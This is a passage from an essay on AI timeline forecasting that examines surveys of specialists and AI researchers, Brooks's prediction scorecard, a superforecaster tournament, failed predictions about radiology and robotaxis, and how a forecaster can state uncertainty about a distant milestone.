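| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data | 5% | Faster in the last 2 to 3 years |
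| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – |

One merit of the method is that each specialist describes the past of a familiar field, which is easier than dating a distant event. Hanson also asked them to judge the field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, because people looking back can redefine a field to include only what went well. Most of the answers fell between 5 and 10%, although the fields have little in common. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates each answer at a constant rate and finds that the median field would reach human level 372 years after 2020.

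### Whether the pace is steady

The result changes enormously if the pace rises. This table shows how long a field would still need.

| Pace of progress | After covering 5% in 20 years | After covering 10% in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 380 years | 180 years |
| Doubles every 50 years | 124 years | 83 years |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 years | 49 years |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 years | 30 years |

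A falling pace of progress has an equally large effect. If the pace halved every 20 years, a field that had covered 5% of the way to human level would cover only another 5% in total and never reach it.

Hanson's respondents disagreed about whether the pace was steady. Of nine answers, three were "steady", four "faster" and two "slower". All four reports of acceleration date from 2014 or later, and three placed it within the previous few years. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was spreading through AI at the time. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) still mentions only one report of acceleration, presumably because the other three came after AI Impacts first published it.

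Even if progress has been steady, it may have depended on computing getting cheaper at a rate that cannot last. In IEEE Spectrum in 2017, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber noted that computing becomes roughly ten times cheaper every five years. On that trend, a researcher in 2012 could buy 10,000 times as much computing as one in 1992 for the same money. A field that covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in those 20 years would need 19 more such periods at the same pace. If the trend continued throughout, computing would become another 10^76 times cheaper, which is physically impossible.

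Human-level ability doesn't seem to require it either. In the same issue, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the human cortex at perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, on 20 watts. If computing drives progress, the specialists' percentages probably make the goal look too distant. Similarly, someone whose savings grow by 10% a year has only a tenth of the target sum 24 years before reaching it. Hanson's extrapolation is more plausible if progress depends on human insight, since cheap computing does not help people who don't know what to build. Hanson and his critics can't settle which of the two drives progress by asking specialists for percentages.

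### Which specialists and which fields

The choice of respondents matters almost as much as the pace. Open Philanthropy objected that Hanson's respondents were just the people he happened to ask. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question and used 107 of the answers. Extrapolated in the same way, those answers gave a median wait of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the wait in Hanson's sample. Hanson replied that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested that AI Impacts try restricting its sample in the same way.

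| Time in the field | Respondents in 2016 | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

So Hanson was right that experience makes a large difference, though the 142-year figure comes from eight people and is still far short of 372. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may overrate recent progress, or that veterans may be averaging a fast recent period with a slow earlier one. Two thirds of respondents said progress was accelerating, which favours the second explanation. However, the survey covered only machine learning, and it may have missed slower fields that human-level AI also needs.

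AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. If every field has to get there, Husfeldt's answer implies a wait of about 4,000 years. The fields may not advance separately, because one method can improve many of them at once. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did this for translation, summarising and answering questions. Kautz's 2016 figure of 10% for language implied another 180 years, but ChatGPT appeared six years later. People still dispute whether such systems understand language as people do, but few would now say that human-level language ability is 170 years away. The low figures for robotics look much more accurate, since robots still handle objects far less well than people do.

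In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson answered the objection that recent breakthroughs had brought human-level AI closer. He had seen earlier AI booms, and in each one people pointed to demonstrations of computers doing new things. He granted that AlphaGo was an unusually large advance, but thought it no larger than the advances computing had occasionally produced over 70 years. He also observed that a few papers never receive most of a field's citations, and that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800.

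This is good evidence against a sudden leap to human-level AI from a much lower level, but weaker evidence about how far away it is. Many small improvements can add up quickly if thousands more people and far more money go into making them. The earlier booms show only that excitement is a poor sign of how close human-level AI is.

### Demonstration and deployment

Brooks first argues that people infer too much from a machine's performance on one task. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 interview, he described a news story claiming that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo. The story was about one taxi that made four round trips a day on the same route, with a person in the driver's seat. A machine that engineers have prepared for only one route can't necessarily drive others, but people naturally assume it can because a human driver could.

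His second argument concerns speed. In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, distinguished four processes that people confuse:

- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. The line of work from the first model of a neuron in 1943 to today's LLMs took more than sixty years.
- Publicity can spread within months. Advertisements for "AI agents" went from nowhere to nearly every San Francisco bus with AI advertising in about a year.
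- Software typically takes twenty years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. By 2026 Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi company, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.
- Reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of use on a large scale.

These figures help explain why predictions of imminent change so often fail, but they do little to support a distant arrival date. Suppose a technology needs twenty years of research, twenty more to spread and fifty to change the economy. The capability would exist after twenty years, even though the economic change would take ninety. To put human-level AI a century away, Brooks has to argue that the research alone will take a century.

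A reader asked Brooks whether generative AI might be shortening these cycles. He answered that "There is no reason to assume that this time is different" and attributed the idea to a wish to live at a special moment. That wish is common, but the reader was asking about evidence. Deployment also sometimes goes faster than Brooks expects. In January 2026 he wrote that the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had surprised him. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an increase of 38% a year.

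### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks's dated predictions from 1 January 2018 offer a partial test of his judgement. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) marks them himself and concludes that they held up "pretty well", though he had been "a little too optimistic". In late July he settled seven more in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some of them before their dates. The table gives a selection.

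| Capability | Date given in 2018 | State in 2026, as Brooks describes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | LLMs, in 2023 |
| Electric cars at 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in five, aiming for ten by the end of the year |
| Robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
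| Talking assistant that remembers long-term context | In use in 2025 | Not achieved |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | Between 2022 and 2026 | Both companies have paused flights |
| Driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one city | Not before 2032 | Something that looks like it, since 2024 |

Brooks's predictions were far more accurate than the car industry's. He also tracks twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives were making in 2017. By his count, none of the eighteen that had come due by the end of 2025 had come true. People who called him a pessimist in 2018 were wrong about electric cars and most of the robots.

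The driverless taxi is the clearest case where Brooks may have been too pessimistic. Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out before 2032, and it arrived eight years early on a fourteen-year forecast. Brooks classes this as "hemming and hawing" rather than a miss, because control-centre staff advise the cars when they get stuck and the cars don't always stop where he asks. But in July he relaxed his definition for the prediction about 50 cities and agreed to accept services with remote helpers. If he applied the relaxed definition to the 2032 prediction, the awkward drop-offs would be his only remaining reason not to count it as a miss.

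Whether LLMs count as a success for Brooks's prediction is also debatable. He predicted something "beyond deep learning", but he explains in the same scorecard that LLMs are built from the same kind of network with many more layers. Someone who relied on the prediction in 2018 might reasonably have left deep learning just before its greatest success. Brooks readily admits that he had no idea the big new thing would be LLMs.

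Most of the list consists of "no earlier than" dates, which are wrong only if the capability comes early and stay correct even if it comes centuries late or never. Brooks now calls several of his correct dates wildly optimistic. The scorecard is good evidence that he can recognise what will not happen within about eight years. It cannot show whether he knows when anything will happen, which he would have to know to defend 2200 or 2300. One of the 19 predictions still open is that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and even that date is only thirty years after the forecast.

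### Missing discoveries

Another argument for distant dates is based on what machines still cannot do. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to start his own company, made this argument at a summit in India in February 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he thinks human-level systems will need to understand the physical world, keep lasting memories, reason and plan. He argues that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions, so more training on text will not bring them to human level. All the public text on the internet amounts to about 10^14 bytes, roughly the amount of data a child takes in through sight in four years.

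Brooks has a similar list. He thinks a conversational agent needs a memory for events and probably continuous learning, and that robots for elder care need much better control of force and touch. He also expects researchers to look for replacements for today's artificial neurons, which follow a design from 1960, but doesn't expect a clear winner by 2036.

Human-level AI may well be far off if each of these problems needs a discovery that nobody has made, but people who accept much of the list give very different dates. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AI. Hassabis said they could not produce a new theory of physics or a new style of art, and that robots were far behind people. He nevertheless expected human-level AI in five to ten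 years, and a few months later he gave 2030, plus or minus a year. Even for people who agree on which abilities are missing, the date depends on how fast they think researchers will develop them.

To see what kind of forecast the argument supports, consider a simple model in which researchers must make several discoveries one after another. Each discovery is equally likely to come in any year, as with the mathematical conjectures in the previous section. The average total wait is 150 years in every row of the table.

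| Discoveries needed | Average wait for each | 90% interval for the total | Chance of arrival between years 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 years | 8 to 449 years | 25% |
| 3 | 50 years | 41 to 315 years | 44% |
| 10 | 15 years | 81 to 236 years | 72% |
| 23 | 6.5 years | 102 to 205 years | 90% |

To be 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive 100 to 200 years from now, a forecaster would have to know that about 23 discoveries remain and how quickly they come. Nobody knows either number. If each discovery takes 7.5 years on average, but the number remaining is equally likely to be 5, 10, 20 or 40, the chance of arrival within a century is nearly a half. The chance of arrival in the century after that is only about a quarter, and the remaining probability is for later dates. Researchers might also shorten the wait by working on the problems at the same time or solving several with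 one method.

Hanson believes that a capable mind consists of a great many specialised tools, each developed through modest improvements, rather than a few deep principles. If he is right, the range of likely dates for human-level AI would be narrower, because the total time taken by many small steps is more predictable. The date still depends on how many steps there are, which he tried to measure by surveying specialists.

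The number of known problems can also grow as researchers make progress. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success, from recognising images to passing the bar exam, teaches people more about what human-level ability involves, so the goal seems to move further away. For example, The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps to lead Google's work on its Gemini models, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but now thinks they still need to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs. If the goal keeps moving like this, Hanson's specialists overestimated how much of the distance they had covered. It could equally mean that people raise their standard whenever a machine meets it, which would delay the announcement of human-level AI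 more than its arrival.

### Who still expects a long wait in 2026

Brooks remains the most prominent defender of very distant dates. He still predicts that before 2050 no robot will have any real idea of its own existence, or understand, as a six-year-old does, that people exist. He writes in his January scorecard that an LLM responds to a question with "something that sounds like an answer" rather than an actual answer. He sees real progress in coding assistants, which he calls a narrow use, and expects the important work of the next decade to be controlling what LLMs can output and do.

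Hanson gave his median date of roughly 2150 when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were new. In the same piece, he guessed that brain emulations were "a bit more likely" than AI based on LLMs to reach human level first, so he did not base his date only on the survey of AI specialists.

Other well-known sceptics give much shorter timelines. LeCun calls LLMs a dead end and says "We still don't have a robot that can do what a cat can do", but he describes a wait of years. Marcus wrote in mid-2026, "We won't see AGI this decade", and preferred Hassabis's earlier forecast of five to ten years to Hassabis's later one of about 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for "broad timelines" in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), but thinks that AI able to transform society is probably about a decade away. He also warns against treating "we don't know" as permission to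 carry on as usual.

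## How have predictions about AI turned out so far?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Nobody can check a forecast of 2150 yet, but forecasters have also predicted when AI would reach smaller milestones, such as winning a mathematics medal or driving a taxi. Some of those predictions were far too early and others far too late.

### A poll from 1972

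In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence took part in a poll about its future. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that the respondents' estimates of the time until human-level AI split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

The 20-year predictions had proved wrong by 1992. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and its surveys of AI researchers, pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost three quarters of all the predictions had not yet been proved wrong in January 2015.

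The median answer was 50 years, which meant 2022. Hardly anyone claims human-level AI existed by then, so these answers were wrong too. Respondents seem to have had only five options, and Grace suggests that people who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If so, some of the 50-year answers came from people whose actual forecasts failed even earlier.

The scientists who chose "more than 50 years" were a rare example of specialists correctly predicting that a technology was at least half a century away. However, their answer had no latest date, so it could be wrong only if the machine arrived within 50 years. Some of them may have been thinking of 60 years and others of 500.

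The poll is also evidence against the common story that early AI researchers always expected success within a couple of decades. Simon's twenty-year prediction in 1965 fits that story, but the median wait predicted in the poll seven years later was longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of the surveys Grace knew of in 2015. She counts 63 answers to Michie's question, and only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of published dates.

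People who volunteer a prediction in public may differ from people who answer a poll. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than survey answers do. It attributes a larger gap, of around two decades, to the optimism of people who choose to work in some parts of the field. Both figures are rough guesses, but they suggest famous quotations make past researchers look more optimistic than they were.

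### Ninety-five published dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to judge these public statements. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year by which human-level AI was given a 50% chance if the forecaster gave probabilities, and the median expert's answer if the prediction came from a group.

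Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often, can break it into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive does so rarely, about a machine nobody has built, and usually gets no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that needs only effort and money from work that needs new insights. Project managers can often estimate how long the first kind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove a major conjecture. A forecaster who predicts human-level AI by extending a trend in computer speed until it matches the brain therefore has to show that no new insights are needed, and many skip that step.

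Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Both groups seemed to favour dates 16 to 25 years away, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions in that range. If this were true, years of work in AI would apparently not make a person any better at predicting when it will arrive.

The comparison was based on a spreadsheet mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date. Exactly 62 predictions in that column were labelled "expert authority", which meant that they relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. As a result, an AI researcher who gave an argument was counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers could be counted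 as an expert. Brooks, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, using an edited version of the data.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
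| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers' predictions resemble those of futurists, while people who are neither AI researchers nor futurists are much more pessimistic. Among AI researchers outside the AGI field, predictions of more than 75 years were almost as common as predictions of 10 to 25. Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse, but they contradict the old joke that experts always say twenty years. A minority has regularly claimed that human-level AI is about a century away.

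The correction removes one argument that experts are inaccurate, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. Armstrong and Sotala's other evidence against experts is how much they disagree. Two experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so at least one of the two must be wrong by 25 years or more. AI Impacts accepts this point about individual predictions but notes that the whole collection could still be informative, just as the average of many bad guesses at a weight can be close.

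Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest, and found that both groups clustered at about the same number of years ahead. They inferred that newer predictions might share the same faults. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes any prediction of "a hundred years" made after 1950. The failed predictions therefore had to be fairly short, and because the whole collection was full of short predictions, some resemblance was likely anyway.

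Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that human-level AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The writer Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. The pattern therefore does not seem to explain how people choose their dates.

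### The surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids some of these problems because it asks everyone the same question, including people who would not have volunteered a prediction. Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The typical respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by a year between 2040 and 2050.

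AI Impacts began its larger series in 2016. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first two rounds surveyed people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. The 2023 and 2024 rounds covered six venues. The questions hardly changed, so the answers show how opinion shifted. The table gives the number of years from each round to a 50% chance.

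| Round | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 45 years | 122 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 38 years | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 24 years | 93 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 18 years | 74 years |

The 50% date for tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060 (Portfolio gives 2059). Over the next two and a half years, it moved 18 years earlier.

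The predicted date for occupations first moved later, from 2138 to 2164, while language models and image generators improved greatly. It then moved 66 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and December 2024.

Forecasters who learn nothing new should move their predicted date slightly later as years pass without the machine arriving. The researchers moved theirs much earlier, so many of them must have seen something they had not expected. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and GPT-4 followed a few months later. It is reasonable to change a forecast after a surprise, but the 2022 respondents' predicted wait until every occupation could be automated nearly halved within thirty months, which shows that the earlier figure had little support.

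Some of the change could come from asking different people, since the 2023 round added four venues. That cannot explain the further move in 2024, when AI Impacts again invited authors from six venues. A 2019 survey went back to some of the people who had answered in 2016. Zhang and colleagues report in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that this group's date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076 despite three years of rapid progress in deep learning, although so few people took part that the change could be chance.

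In the same survey, most respondents got a different definition, in which "human-level" machine intelligence means that machines together can do almost all economically relevant tasks. Their 50% date was 2060, very close to the 2016 and 2022 results. The match means little, because doing "almost all" tasks should be easier than doing "every" task and so should have an earlier date.

The 2016 round also contains a close relative of the claim that human-level AI is 100 to 200 years away. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers for the automation of every occupation were a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 and a 90% chance within 200. They put 40% of the probability between years 100 and 200, and they imply a yearly hazard of about 0.2% for the first fifty years, 1.2% for the next fifty and 1.6% for the century after that. (The 122 years in the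 table comes from averaging everyone's fitted curves instead of taking the median answer.)

So these researchers thought full automation was somewhat more likely to come in the first 100 years than in the second 100. Brooks, and Hanson in 2017, were far more certain of a long wait. The researchers also disagreed widely, which the median answers don't show. On the question about tasks, respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, while those from North America gave a 50% chance within 74 years, though both groups published at the same conferences.

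The wording of a survey question affects predictions about as much as news about AI does. In 2023, asking people for years instead of probabilities brought the predicted date for AI to do every task 17 years closer, while the year in which ChatGPT appeared moved the combined date by 13 years. The gap between the dates for tasks and for occupations was even larger in every round. The dates from these surveys therefore depend on the choice of question, which most newspaper reports leave out.

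The respondents aren't a perfect sample of people who know about AI either. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who might well have given earlier dates, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The survey's dates could also be too early, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field's potential. It says the most important problem, though, is that nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive. The 2024 answers were also already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

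### Forecasts of narrow tasks

Nobody can check these researchers' dates for human-level AI, but they also predicted when machines would reach smaller milestones. In 2016 they expected machines to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031 and writing a bestselling book by 2049.

AI could write essays earlier than predicted. ChatGPT was writing passable ones in November 2022, and teachers soon complained about them. Self-driving trucks look less advanced than AI essay writing did when its predicted date was equally far away. Aurora, an American company, began to carry freight without a driver on a Texas motorway in 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

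In early 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities checked the forecasts for the survey's 32 narrow tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. By its count, the researchers' probabilities implied that machines would have managed about nine of the tasks by then, and machines had managed ten, so the predicted dates as a whole were neither too early nor too late. Multiplying or dividing all the predicted waits by one and a half would have made the forecasts worse.

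The researchers judged the general speed of progress well over six or seven years, but showed little ability to tell which tasks would be done sooner. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every task a 50% chance. A forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21.

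The score also depends on judgement calls. It was 0.19 until Rethink Priorities revised its judgement on two tasks, one of which involved the video game StarCraft. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that two others, sorting very large lists and writing good Python code, should not count as achieved, because the survey required a particular kind of neural network and the tasks had been done by other methods. For sorting, Rethink Priorities relied on an algorithm that used machine learning to sort up to a billion numbers over three times as fast as common methods, and Stein-Perlman seems to have conceded. There will be much more room for disputes like this over whether a machine has matched humans at everything.

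Forecasts in the 2022 round were less accurate on some of the same tasks. Respondents still predicted that it would take several years for AI to do things that ChatGPT could do within months of the survey, and at least one that a machine had arguably done already. Their forecasts for answering open-ended factual questions had fallen from about ten years to about three, which was still too long. Good overall accuracy from 2016 to early 2023 therefore did not guarantee accuracy afterward.

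### A tournament with superforecasters

AI researchers may be the wrong people to ask. Tetlock's later work identified "superforecasters", people from many professions with exceptionally good records in forecasting contests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped to found, brought some of them together with specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The 169 participants gave probabilities, argued with each other and revised their answers. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results.

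Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results that language models achieved on three standard tests, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
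| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Only three years earlier, superforecasters, whose main skill is choosing sensible probabilities, had given that about one chance in 43.

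All four misses, however, follow from one mistake: underestimating how fast language models would improve. Even a well-calibrated forecaster can be surprised once like this, and it takes many unrelated questions to show that someone's probabilities are wrong. The results do show that forecasting expertise did not protect against this surprise, and that the more sceptical group did worse.

The specialists' advantage on AI may come from a general optimism about their own subjects rather than a better understanding of AI. On the climate questions, both groups were too optimistic, and the specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters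 and 600,000 from specialists. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which both rules work well. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

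The institute had hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to decide whose views about the distant future to trust, but it found that participants who did well up to 2025 were no more or less worried about a catastrophe by 2100 than those who did badly. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

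The institute also periodically asks a standing panel of AI experts new questions. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expects 10%. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, and the median expert expected far less than the heads of the leading AI companies. If these forecasts are wrong in the same way as the tournament's, the people who predict the earliest dates will be closest to the truth. But those people also have products to sell, and some of them have been badly wrong before.

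### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told an audience in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. The five-year deadline passed in 2021, and the ten-year deadline is November 2026.

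Hospitals are still hiring radiologists. American programmes offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed over 50% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. Programs that read scans have become common, and on some narrow tasks they match or beat specialists. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

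That defence is half right. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures, and a hospital needs somebody to take responsibility for a diagnosis. A program can get better at reading many kinds of image without being able to do the job. But Hinton's advice was about careers, so the job mattered more to his audience than the image reading. A student who followed his advice in 2016 would have left a profession that was short of people ten years later.

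Forecasters also expected driverless cars too early. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience the company's self-driving cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in October 2020, three years late and only in part of suburban Phoenix. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. The industry predictions that Brooks tracks have been no more accurate.

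Across the tournament and these failures, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well in written tests, where the questions are fixed and errors do no harm. They overestimated how soon it would do work in hospitals and on roads, where rare cases matter and somebody is liable. This distinction fits the large gap between the survey answers for tasks and for occupations, even though the survey told people to ignore adoption. It also gives sceptics many correct predictions about jobs to point to, while enthusiasts have many about tests.

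The pattern has exceptions. One is gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is a hard test. Coding is another, because programmers use AI models for real work and the models improved more slowly on coding tests than some enthusiasts expected.

Those enthusiasts included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over the programming work at a leading company by early 2027, speeds up its own development and far surpasses people by about the end of that year. In February 2026 they graded the scenario's concrete predictions for 2025. They judged that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their descriptions of what AI would be like were on schedule.

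One of the scenario's incorrect predictions was that the best models would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model fixes bugs in real software, by the middle of 2025. The best published scores were about 75% that summer and 81% at the end of the year.

At 65% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario placed ten months away would take about fifteen months. Stretching the whole scenario by the same factor would move its final stage from the end of 2027 to the spring of 2029. This calculation is crude because the later events depend on AI speeding up research. If AI speeds up research less than predicted, those events could come much more than sixteen months late or not happen at all. Some of the authors already expected a later date than 2027 when they published the scenario. Their grade also covers only the opening months, for which they predicted nothing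 extraordinary.

Still, they gave figures that could be proved wrong within a year, and then reported that progress had been slower than they predicted. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest also invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track something like the "AI 2027 worldview". One question concerned RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that human experts had also worked on. The forecasters expected AI to close most of its gap with the best human result during the year.

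*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that by mid-2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the median human expert on five of the tasks when given 32 hours in total. OpenAI had announced its o3 model, with strong test results, while AI Digest was still collecting forecasts. People who answered after the announcement were generally more optimistic about the coming year than those who had answered a few days or weeks before.

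## How can a forecaster state uncertainty about a distant AI milestone?

On 21 April 1972, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", told Donald Michie in a letter that it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. The time to reach this goal, he wrote, "may be five hundred years, but it may be only five years". He gave such a wide range because some fundamental discoveries were missing, and researchers had probably not even identified the fundamental problems.

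He repeated the figures in December, in notes meant to justify further funding from the US defence research agency. In the letter he had said only that both waits were possible, but in the notes he wrote that the work "will take between five years and five hundred years". This is a stronger claim because it rules out both a longer wait and failure. He gave no probabilities in either document.

McCarthy used his range to warn Michie not to rule out a short wait or a long one. But three people could all accept that range as roughly a 90% interval and still expect the milestone at very different times.

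| How the probability is spread | Median date | Chance within 50 years | Chance between years 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the years from 5 to 500 | About 2225 | 13% | 18% |
| One discovery, equally likely to come in any year, with an average wait of 150 years | 2076 | 28% | 25% |
| Evenly over each doubling of the wait, so that years 5 to 10 count as much as years 250 to 500 | 2022 | 50% | 14% |

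McCarthy wrote that "a stroke of genius" might be necessary, which best fits the case of one discovery, but in December he added that researchers might have to make many discoveries in succession. Depending on which case a forecaster assumes, the chance of arrival by 2022 ranges from about one in eight to one in two, a difference that matters to anyone making plans. McCarthy told Michie that policy on human-level AI could wait, because he expected people who knew how to build it to understand its consequences much better. His advice therefore depended on how much warning those people would get.

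### What a usable forecast contains

A forecaster first has to say what event would settle the forecast and who will judge it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute's own panellists judge whether AGI exists, and more than half of them must agree that it does.

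Even this careful definition leaves gaps. A footnote in the same report sets a higher standard, a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks, and doesn't mention cost. The definition also relies on a panel of judges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the panel as a three-year survey, but the forecast runs to 2100, so respondents have to imagine how a similar panel would vote decades from now.

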